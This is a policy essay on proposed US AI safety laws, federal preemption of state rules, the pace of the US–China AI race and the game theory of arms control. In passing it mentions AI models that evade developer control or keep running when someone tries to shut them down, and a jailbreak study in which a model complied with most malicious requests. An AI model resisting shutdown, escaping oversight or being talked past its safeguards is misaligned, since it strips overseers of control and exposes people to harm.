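| Human Control Over AI Act | Models capable of recursive self-improvement until safeguards exist | Congress, through the statute | Planned |
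| AI Kill Switch Act | Systems that cause certain catastrophes | Secretary of Homeland Security | Planned |

Anthropic's draft uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion as the FRONTIER Act, but the government would need a judge's order to halt a model. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the danger must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department, which could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. No other part of the government could suspend it. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) adds that, in the framework behind the draft, the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if it had more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or a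 yearly AI research budget above $1 billion.

A company that lost access to its best models for almost three weeks, and that the Trump administration has also banned from the Pentagon, has good reason to want a judge to protect it from a hostile official. But a court case takes time, and if a model were already helping to build its successor, that work would go on while the government prepared its case and persuaded a judge. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is also weaker than the outline Amodei published six weeks later, which included speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

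Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter plan would change the industry more than any of the testing bills. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a charter, renewable every ten years, and those worth $1 billion or more would need theirs from Congress. High-risk systems would have to pass tests in isolated government facilities before release, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown. This would slow all the companies at once, at least at release. But the plan doesn't yet define an AI company, and it also covers union seats on boards, copyright and the break-up of companies that own both AI systems and infrastructure, so it would unite many opponents. A developer whose right to operate depended on a vote in Congress would also have a strong reason to spend heavily on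 elections.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Sanders and Casar, goes furthest. It would pause advanced development until a new agency could protect the public. This satisfies the first requirement of a remedy, because no American company could lawfully gain by racing while another waited. What the ban covers depends on how the bill defines superintelligence. Crowell & Moring list, among other criteria, the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without permission and to keep running when someone tries to shut the system down. Current models already do some of these things, so the ban would cover products on sale today if meeting one criterion were enough. If a model had to meet all of them, a developer could remove one capability and release the model with the others.

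Ro Khanna's planned bill would ban recursive self-improvement, with criminal penalties, while Ted Lieu's would require companies to keep a working off switch. In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar have drafted a bill on catastrophic risks.

### Who gives up the state laws?

The hardest dispute in Congress is over whether federal law should override state laws, which is called preemption. Companies want preemption because following one national rule costs less than following fifty state ones. Most Democrats resist it because states have acted while Congress has not.

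Attempts at broad preemption of state AI laws have failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on these laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Representatives Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze in a June 2026 draft bill. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes this freeze as covering state laws that specifically regulated how companies develop models. The leaders of the House Democrats' AI commission said the draft could not be a basis for productive talks. On 16 June, 203 state legislators, 98 of them Republicans, asked Congress to drop the freeze (Axios, *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan*, 2026).

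The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption of state law to three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and enforce their general laws. The narrower scope won some support. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which favours mandatory audits, called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far but asked that state laws stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and large companies would have at least a year to publish their frameworks. If preemption took effect before then, companies could have fewer duties in the meantime than they do today.

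Trahan's redraft switches to "floor preemption", under which the federal law displaces only weaker state laws. Courts would have to decide which state laws are weaker, which isn't always obvious. For example, a state might set a stricter deadline for incident reports than the federal law does, such as 24 hours, but cover fewer companies, such as only those with a billion users.

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge them in court and threatened some states' broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that neither the president nor a federal agency can cancel a state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But pressure can work before a court rules. Colorado replaced its AI law with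 a milder one after Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier models cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

Company lobbying doesn't always succeed. In May, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The group claims that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, but $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI.

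Anthropic's position has changed during the negotiations. In June it said that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law". Its October draft would override state rules in the same three areas as the FRONTIER Act, and in November Amodei proposed letting states go further. The June and October positions are consistent if Anthropic thinks its draft is strong enough, but its critics dispute that it is.

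### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

From January, the Democrats will control both chambers, but Trump will still be able to veto bills. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate, so the Democrats would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. They would need four Republicans even to end debate in the Senate, which normally takes 60 votes.

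A simple scale shows why preemption matters so much to a deal. Suppose that, on a scale of strictness from 0 to 10, existing state laws rate 3, Trump wants 1 and the Democrats want 7. Trump would veto anything above 3 and the Democrats would reject anything below it, since each side prefers the present laws, so they can't agree on any change. Now suppose a single national rule is worth 2 points of strictness to Trump. He would accept a rule as strict as 5 if it displaced state laws, and the Democrats would gain 2 points. They should take that deal only if they value the states' freedom to go beyond 5 at less than 2 points. Floor preemption preserves that freedom, but it removes much of the deal's benefit to Trump and the companies.

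In its March 2026 framework, the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and Trump has since encouraged the industry to police itself, as in the White House Accord. Obernolte and his Republican co-sponsors want federal rules that apply to a few large companies. Representative Scott Franklin says in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) that start-ups should not have to deal with needless red tape. The CCIA wants consistency above all. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that its head, Matt Schruers, told a conference on 1 December that preemption for its own sake was not the aim. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center answered that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

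The Democrats also have to agree with each other. Hakeem Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker of the House, has not ruled out a special panel on AI, and Chuck Schumer, the party's Senate leader, has not said whether he wants a joint committee. Rivalry over committees can shape the law. The FRONTIER Act would make Section 8 the only way for any federal official to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, which suits the committees that oversee the Commerce Department. Lieu's bill would give Homeland Security a shutdown power. Congress could pass both only if it specified which department decides when the two disagree.

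AP reports that 64% of Americans in a September poll thought AI was developing too fast, and some Republicans have joined proposals to slow it. Sponsors could also attach AI rules to a bill that the president is reluctant to veto, as supporters of chip-export limits are trying to do with the annual defence bill. A law on audits and incident reports has a fair chance of passing this way, but one that limits the pace of development would need Trump to accept what he has dismissed as the work of "negative forces", or enough Republicans to vote to override his veto.

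The states may act first. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, according to Lau and colleagues, and Doug Fiefia, who wrote the failed Utah bill, plans to bring it back. Every new state law raises the companies' costs, which gives them a reason to accept a stricter federal law in exchange for a single rule.

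## How far can one country slow down alone?

An American law could slow every American developer at once, but Moonshot and DeepSeek could carry on in China. Opponents of such a law say it would let the Chinese companies win the race. David Sacks has argued that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead of China", so "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours. A country can partly calculate how much it can slow down before a rival overtakes it.

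### What a lead can buy

Suppose a country is *L* months ahead of its rival and slows to a fraction *r* of the rival's speed. The rival then gains 1 − *r* months of progress on it every month, and catches up after

*L*/(1 − *r*) months.

A country with a six-month lead can run at half its rival's speed for 12 months before the rival catches up, or at three-quarters speed for 24 months. It makes six months of progress in the first case and 18 in the second, so either way it ends up six months behind where it would have been at its rival's speed. The delay gained by the time the rival catches up always equals the lead, and a gentler slowdown only spreads it over a longer period.

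A country acting alone can get the extra year or two that Amodei wants only if it leads its rival by 12 to 24 months. It may gain less than its full lead if models are already close to the critical level of capability. Suppose the leader would reach that level in 12 months at its present speed, and the rival in 18. At three-quarters speed, the leader would take 16 months, a delay of only four. At half speed it would take 24 months, so the rival would get there first.

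Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in early 2025, Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country two years ahead could perhaps spend six months of its lead on safety and still be 18 months ahead. He also agreed that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down alone, calling that argument "absolutely correct". Most estimates now put the American lead at little more than six months.

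### A safety floor on the leader alone

The danger of the race depends on how careful the winner is, so knowing that the leader would be overtaken isn't enough to determine it. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to show what happens when a law sets a safety floor, or minimum safety level, for the leader but not its rival. The figures below come from this extension, not from their paper. They assume that there are two developers, one in each country, who know each other's capabilities, that the leader obeys its law, and that each country values the outcomes exactly as its developer does.

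If the lead is 0.1 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader wins at a safety level of 0.2 when there is no law. If the leader's country sets a legal floor of 0.8, the rival can win at any level below 0.7. The rival overtakes because winning is worth almost 0.7 to it, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.4. The leader's country loses the race, but the risk of disaster falls from 80% to just over 30%. The country is also better off, because its expected payoff rises from 0.2 (a 0.2 probability of getting the whole prize) to almost 0.35 (a probability of almost 0.7 of getting half the prize's value).

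| Floor on the leader | Winner | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster | Value to the leader's country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Leader | 0.2 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | Rival | 0.15 | 85% | 0.08 |
| 0.4 | Rival | 0.3 | 70% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | Rival | 0.7 | 30% | 0.35 |

With these numbers, a weak one-sided law is worse than none. A floor of 0.25 is just high enough to let the rival win by being even more careless than the leader would have been without the law. The floor has to be above 0.3 to reduce the risk and above 0.5 to benefit the leader's country.

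The law stops benefiting the leader's country once enmity between the two countries reaches about 0.83. At an enmity of 1, a rival's safe victory is worth nothing to the leader's country, so that country gets 0 if the law sets a floor of 0.8, compared with 0.1 if there is no law.

The calculation also assumes that the rival takes as much care as it can while still winning. If it won at a safety level of 0.3 when it could have won at 0.7, the leader's country would get only 0.15. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China, gives some reason to worry that a Chinese rival would take less care than it could. By 2025 only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic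 competes with these companies, but the comparison with American models comes from the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

### How far behind is China?

Recent estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models mostly range from four to nine months. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. For open-weight models, Epoch AI gives a shorter lag of four months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla puts that lag at 4.4 months. 80,000 Hours estimates a gap of six and a half months across dozens of tests.

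The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and models. The seven-month average goes back to 2023 and includes closed Chinese models, while the four-month average covers only 2026 and only open-weight models. Mozilla bases its figure on the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long they would take people. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy.

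Release dates can also understate the US lead. ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. It therefore adds two months to Epoch AI's estimate of seven.

Most published figures also measure the wrong gap for this purpose. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will take to reach where the leader is now. Published figures usually give the backward-looking gap because it requires no forecast, but the formula for being caught uses the forward-looking one. If the American developers covered the distance in six months and the Chinese developers move at three quarters of their speed, the backward-looking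 gap is six months and the forward-looking gap is eight.

The gap may have grown in the autumn. At the start of September, the best open model was three points behind the best closed model on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Mozilla. By late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between, so some of the increase comes from the new tests. Six months is a reasonable figure to plan with, based on the four months measured in 2026 plus ChinaTalk's two months for unreleased models.

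### Followers who copy

The formula assumes that the rival keeps its speed, but Chinese developers learn from American models. The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer prompts one model and trains another on its answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that companies also use it legitimately, such as to make smaller versions of their own models. Distillation can be very effective. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. The article also cites Anthropic's claim that five Chinese companies collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

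ChinaTalk describes an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That alone should put them about 13 months ahead, but distillation lets the Chinese developers recover about half of that lead. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following slightly higher, since followers can also buy training data more cheaply a few months later, steal secrets, and read about methods that others have shown to work.

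Suppose half of China's monthly progress comes from following American developers. If the American developers go at half speed, the Chinese ones slow to three quarters, and the gap closes by only a quarter of a month each month. A six-month lead then lasts 24 months instead of 12, and the delay gained is 12 months instead of six. That would be the lower end of what Amodei wants. But the figure of one half is only an illustration. The Institute for Progress estimated how far distillation has moved China forward, which isn't the same as how much China would slow down without new models to copy.

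In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) thinks such estimates are exaggerated. He accepts that answers from a leading model help a new one start to reason, but denies that they are the main source of Chinese progress. If he is right, the delay is closer to six months. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, barred his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese report cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he said that copying Claude would at best keep closing the gap and could hardly put ByteDance ahead. If a leader stopped, a follower that relied on copying would have trouble overtaking it, at least until the follower learned to do its own research.

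American companies are trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99%, and the Hindustan Times article reports that they may cost it 5 to 7% of its revenue. ChinaTalk doubts that they will keep working. Resellers in China still provide access to Claude, and a model that writes software has to show the steps it takes, even when its reasoning is hidden. If the defences do keep working, they will help an American slowdown in one way and hinder it in another. China will fall further behind, but its remaining progress will depend less on American models, so it will slow down less when American companies do.

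The effect on followers also depends on what the law restricts. A limit on research slows the leader directly and the followers indirectly. A longer wait before release may widen the real gap, because the leader continues its work in private while followers have nothing new to copy.

### Chips

Export controls reduce the rival's speed. The United States restricts sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Chhabra (2025), in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testified for Anthropic that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones. Production of American companies' designs was also probably about a hundred times as large.

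Chinese developers have nevertheless obtained many American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Some purchases are legal, including over a million graphics cards that fall just under the limits. According to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department had also approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, though none had shipped by then. Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping its H200, the main chip in dispute.

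More AI chips reach China through smuggling. Anthropic cites a case in which prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. But enforcement can work. 80,000 Hours reports that Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80% when Malaysia started requiring permits to export AI chips.

Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel around American export controls. Until November, the rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to a Chinese company but didn't stop the company from renting the same chips in another country. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such remote access. Tom's Hardware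 reports that the Chinese developer Zhipu has delayed releases for lack of chips, and data centres in the region have computing power to spare. These are early signs that the rule is having an effect, but it is only a few weeks old.

An administration can also easily withdraw an interim rule. The latest version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, proposed for the annual defence bill, would permanently stop China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding chip restrictions.

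If controls reduced China's speed by a quarter, American developers at half speed would keep a six-month lead for 24 months, as in the copying example. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts America's total advantage in computing power at about nine to one, and estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. That might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. Such a developer could cut its speed almost in half and still keep its lead indefinitely. It could also use the time to protect its models from spies, who might otherwise wipe out the lead by stealing them.

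The record so far doesn't show an advantage that large. If American developers had been moving almost twice as fast, the gap should have grown steadily, but in 2026 it was smaller than its average since 2023. Parrack could reply that copying has hidden the difference, and that computing power matters more now that AI does part of the research. Those are reasons to expect a wider gap in future, but a government that slowed its developers today would be relying on that forecast. The AI Futures Project is more cautious and expects the gap to stay about the same size, even though it estimates that export controls make computing about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

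Controls may also make China more hostile. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed the November rule. In the race model, if controls doubled the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, the leader would be no more careful than before.

### Companies that leave and rules that travel

A country might also lose the race if a strict law drove its developers abroad, but moving a whole company would be difficult. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a White House estimate that 74% of the world's computing power is in the United States. Staff would have to move too, and few AI researchers have been leaving. According to Qian, of 100 Chinese-born or Chinese-educated researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at one in 2025. A company that left would still need American chips, and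 Washington could refuse to license their export.

Moving a single training run is much easier, as the engineers with the suitcases showed. American companies could therefore avoid a law that applied only to data centres on American soil by training in Norway or Malaysia. The law could instead apply to companies wherever they train. Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers works this way, covering majority Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. If a law covered any developer with American owners, headquarters or customers, developers would gain little by moving their servers.

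A large market can also help the country that regulates first. Foreign companies that want to sell there have to follow its rules, and may follow them everywhere if making two versions of a product costs more than making one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect, after the European Union's influence on products sold outside Europe. An American law could use this effect by letting developers sell models to American businesses only if they respected the limit.

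Control over its own market gives a country less influence over the pace of foreign AI development than over product safety. A regulator can check whether an imported car has the required brakes, but a Chinese developer could sell a compliant model in America while training a faster-improving one at home. American regulators would need access to the company to find out, and Beijing could refuse. Open-weight models are even harder to control through the market, because customers can download them without buying anything. Kumari reports that Chinese open models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in 2025.

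### Is the lead worth keeping?

The objection to a national law also assumes that losing the lead would be terrible. Trump says that "whoever wins AI wins". Taken literally, that implies an enmity of 1, meaning that a rival's victory would be as bad as an AI disaster. At that level, a minimum safety standard that binds only American developers can only hurt the United States.

Anthropic makes a more detailed case with two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the gaps in its chip controls, stopped distillation, and leads China by 12 to 24 months. It has time to set rules for the technology, and China has reason to bargain. In the second, Chinese models are only a few months behind. Anthropic fears that the Chinese government would then use AI to automate repression and attack foreign computer systems. It also expects that developers in a close race would release models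 before testing them properly, and that governments would be afraid to regulate.

The lead in the first scenario is exactly as long as the delay Amodei wants, so if the United States built that lead, American developers could in principle use all of it for safety work before China caught up. But Anthropic estimates that they could build it by 2028, which may be too late if AI becomes dangerous within the 6 to 12 months that Amodei feared in September.

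Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States should be before it slowed down, nobody could say, and their policies implied that a bigger lead was always better. A slowdown is also supposed to limit some of the ways to extend the lead, such as using AI to speed up American research. A law could address her objection by setting the figure in advance. For example, it could require a slower pace whenever an independent body put the lead above nine months. The body would have to publish a forecast, and companies would surely dispute it.

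Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose. If China's leaders expected superintelligence to give America a decisive military advantage, they might sabotage or attack an American project before it succeeded. Racing would also make the builders more likely to lose control of the system, and success would concentrate so much power that it could undermine American democracy. Katzke and Futerman therefore think the two states are in something like a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best to cooperate if the other does too.

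Their argument is strongest against people who share its premise, which Bauschard (2026) questions in *The Race to What?*. He asks how a small advantage in models turns into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter, and why the United States should expect to control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. If the advantage would be modest, countries have less reason to go to war over it, but also less reason to race for it. A defender of racing can reply that the danger of sabotage doesn't make it safe to stop, because China might carry on in secret. That reply is weaker if inspectors could detect a large project.

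Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on the risks of AI, argues that there is little evidence that China is racing for superintelligence, and that American talk of a race could provoke one. China's main AI programme, "AI+", is meant to get industry and government to use the technology. When the US approved sales of the H200 chip to China, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it, to protect the Chinese chip industry. A government racing for superintelligence would probably have let them buy the chips.

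Some evidence suggests that China is trying to catch up with the United States in AI. Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and in April 2025 Xi Jinping told senior officials to "face up to the gap" in core technologies, according to Chhabra. DeepSeek's founder is pursuing artificial general intelligence, whatever the government wants. Even a company that only wants to sell better programming tools ends up training more capable general models, so China could catch up with a slower United States without aiming to. China's intentions would matter more after that, because its developers would have nobody left to copy and would have to pay for the most expensive research themselves. A government that mainly wanted useful AI in its factories might not think this worth the expense.

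## Why do rival states find arms limits hard to agree?

A country that is afraid to slow down alone can ask its rival to slow down too. States have rarely made such agreements about weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles, so limits that rivals accepted freely are even rarer.

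The most widely accepted definition of arms control comes from Schelling and Morton Halperin. In 1961 they defined it as cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Neither side has to trust the other or give up its ambitions, and an agreement about where troops may move counts as arms control just as a cut in warheads does.

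States also use arms control to compete. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) lists advantage as a purpose alongside disarmament and stability. He shows that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once when it negotiated the 1972 treaty on missile defences. A state offered mutual limits therefore has reason to ask which side they would hurt more.

### Why bargains fail

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why states fight when fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 1, each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. Each can then expect 0.4 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 0.4. An arms race presents the same puzzle, because two states that arm equally both pay for weapons and neither gains an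 advantage over the other.

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* gives two main answers: states have private information that they are tempted to misrepresent, and they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer. He also considers stakes that cannot be divided, but doubts that they matter much in practice.

Private information can lead a state to make an offer that risks war. Suppose state B has to make state A a single offer and doesn't know whether A is strong, with a 70% chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 30% chance. Each side would again lose 0.1 by fighting, so a strong A would refuse anything below 0.6, while a weak one would accept 0.2. If B offers 0.6, it keeps 0.4 for certain. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when A is weak, but when A is strong it gets a war worth 0.2. If A is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer is worth 0.5 to B on average,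 so B makes it and accepts a 50% chance of war. A can't prevent this by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that scholars have relied too heavily on this explanation. In the standard models, war would disappear if both sides knew the truth. Yet 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually understand each other well. Britain went to war in 1939 after it had become more certain of what Hitler wanted and had concluded that it was unwilling to satisfy him.

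Powell also argues that indivisible stakes are a commitment problem. If two states claim a holy site that neither will share, they could toss a coin for it. Each would have the same chance of getting the site as in an evenly matched war, without fighting. But the loser might refuse to hand it over.

### A rival that is about to pull ahead

The commitment problem is most severe when power is about to shift. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 in every period. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole stream is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, today. A would have a 50% chance of winning a war now, but B pulls ahead after one period, and A's chance falls to 20% from then on. The winner of a war keeps the prize permanently, but the war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 in every period.

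By fighting now, A gets (0.5 − 0.1) × 10 = 4. If it waits, the most it can get this period is the whole prize, worth 1. From the next period B could get (0.8 − 0.1) × 10 = 7 by fighting, so B will never settle for less, and the most it can credibly leave A is 3. Waiting is therefore worth at most

1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7,

and A fights. Even 3.7 assumes that B gives as much as it can. If B later offers only what A could then get by fighting, which is (0.2 − 0.1) × 10 = 1, waiting is worth just 1.9. Both states lose by this, since an equal split would have given each of them 5. B would gladly promise A half the prize for good, but A knows that B will have every reason to break that promise once it is stronger.

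Powell derives a general condition. Bargaining breaks down when the growth in the rising state's power, measured by what it could get by fighting, is larger than the surplus that the two sides save by staying at peace. Here B's discounted war value rises by 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, while peace saves only 10 − (4 + 4) = 2. Several small changes would be enough to reverse the result:

| Change | A's value of fighting now | Most A can get by waiting |
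|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| A would still win 24% of the time later | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| A's chance falls to 35% first, and to 20% a period later | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| War costs each side 0.12 per period | 3.80 | 3.88 |
| The discount factor is 0.8 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

B could also close the gap with a payment worth 0.3 from outside the disputed prize, if it paid before becoming stronger. Of the options in this table, slowing the shift helps most. When B gains the same power over two periods, it has time to compensate A while A can still enforce the bargain.

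If B is pulling ahead because it is building a new weapon, the two states can negotiate over the weapon itself. B could agree not to build it, which would preserve the current balance, and an equal split would still be better for both than war. Limits on weapons would not stop B from pulling ahead through faster economic growth. Arms control is therefore a better remedy for shifts in power that come from a particular weapons programme, as long as A can tell whether B has stopped it.

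An advantage in striking first creates a similar problem over a much shorter time. Suppose whichever state attacks first would win 65% of the time, and fighting would set each state back by the equivalent of 10% of the prize. Attacking first is then worth 55% of the prize to either state, and no division can give both that much. A state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. Limits that make a surprise attack less effective can therefore prevent a war even if they leave both sides with plenty of weapons.

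Powell describes another path to war, in which a state can deter its rival only at great expense. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that situation, a treaty would make war less likely even if all it did was save money.

### A long future makes both sides stubborn

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states have to agree on terms before they can enforce them, and that they bargain harder when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, because whoever wins better terms enjoys them for longer. This complicates the usual conclusion that a longer future makes cooperation easier because states can enforce a bargain by threatening to end it, as companies can when they compete repeatedly.

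Suppose states A and B can choose between two treaties. One gives A 0.6 per period and B 0.4, and the other reverses the shares. Without a treaty, both get nothing. A state that cheats gets 1 for one period, and then the treaty collapses. The state with the smaller share will keep the treaty if 0.4/(1 − *δ*) is at least 1, so its discount factor *δ* must be at least 0.6.

Suppose A can accept the worse treaty today or hold out for one period, after which either B gives in or A does. Holding out is the better choice for A if it thinks the chance of B giving in is above 2(1/*δ* − 1).

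| Discount factor | Can the states enforce a treaty? | A holds out if it thinks B's chance of giving in is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | It never holds out |
| 0.65 | Yes | It never holds out |
| 0.7 | Yes | 86% |
| 0.9 | Yes | 22% |
| 0.99 | Yes | 2% |

The states can enforce a treaty without being tempted to hold out for better terms only if their patience is between 0.6 and about 0.67. Very patient states will risk a long deadlock for a small chance of winning the larger share. They would still gain from an eventual treaty, so delay is more likely than permanent failure. But a delay can be very harmful if one side uses it to build the weapon under negotiation.

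Fearon suggests that this may help explain costly standoffs in real trade and arms negotiations. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* makes the related criticism that current debates focus on how to verify a treaty before asking whether the two sides want one. Bargaining would be shorter if states agreed on a principle for dividing the gains, such as equal numbers, but they often disagree about what should be equal.

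### What inspectors learn

States could ease fears of secret cheating by letting inspectors in, but they often refuse. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that they refuse because inspectors who can find a forbidden weapon may also learn how to attack the state they are inspecting.

In their model, state A watches for signs that state B is secretly arming. B's attempt succeeds in any one period with probability *λ*, and if it fails, A detects it with probability *τ*. The attempt costs B *k*. The most A can offer B for complying is *S*, everything the two sides save by having a deal, and *G* is what B would gain by arming successfully instead of being caught and punished. Without inspectors, a deal can deter B from cheating only if

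*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

The left side is the reward B would expect to lose by cheating, and the right side is the profit it would expect from cheating. With a discount factor of 0.9, an *S* of 2, a *G* of 5 and a *k* of 0.1, A has to be able to detect only about 10% of failed attempts if a secret programme has a 10% chance of succeeding each period, but about 56% if the chance is 30%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring.

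A can improve its chance of detecting cheating by inspecting B's bases and factories, but the inspections may also show A where B is weak. Suppose that inspections giving A more than a 40% chance of detection would reveal so much that A would rather attack, or build weapons to exploit B's weaknesses, than keep the deal. If A needs a 56% chance to trust B to comply, no level of inspection suits both states. If B could safely allow 70%, any level between 56% and 70% would work.

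Coe and Vaynman find that a deal is always possible when inspection reveals only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state would learn of a breach immediately and could respond exactly as it would have without a deal, so signing leaves it no worse off. This result depends on the state staying as ready to respond as it was before signing. If it closed its own weapons factories, it would respond more slowly, and its rival would have more to gain by cheating.

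Coe and Vaynman test the theory on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War, for which they compare two pairs of negotiations. In the clearest case, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors had good reason to visit it. But the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and the two countries went to war in 2003.

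Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it against Germany. The great powers did limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. In a 1951 estimate that Coe and Vaynman quote, American intelligence analysts recognised that more thorough inspection would leave the Soviet Union less able to hide weapons but would put more American secrets at risk.

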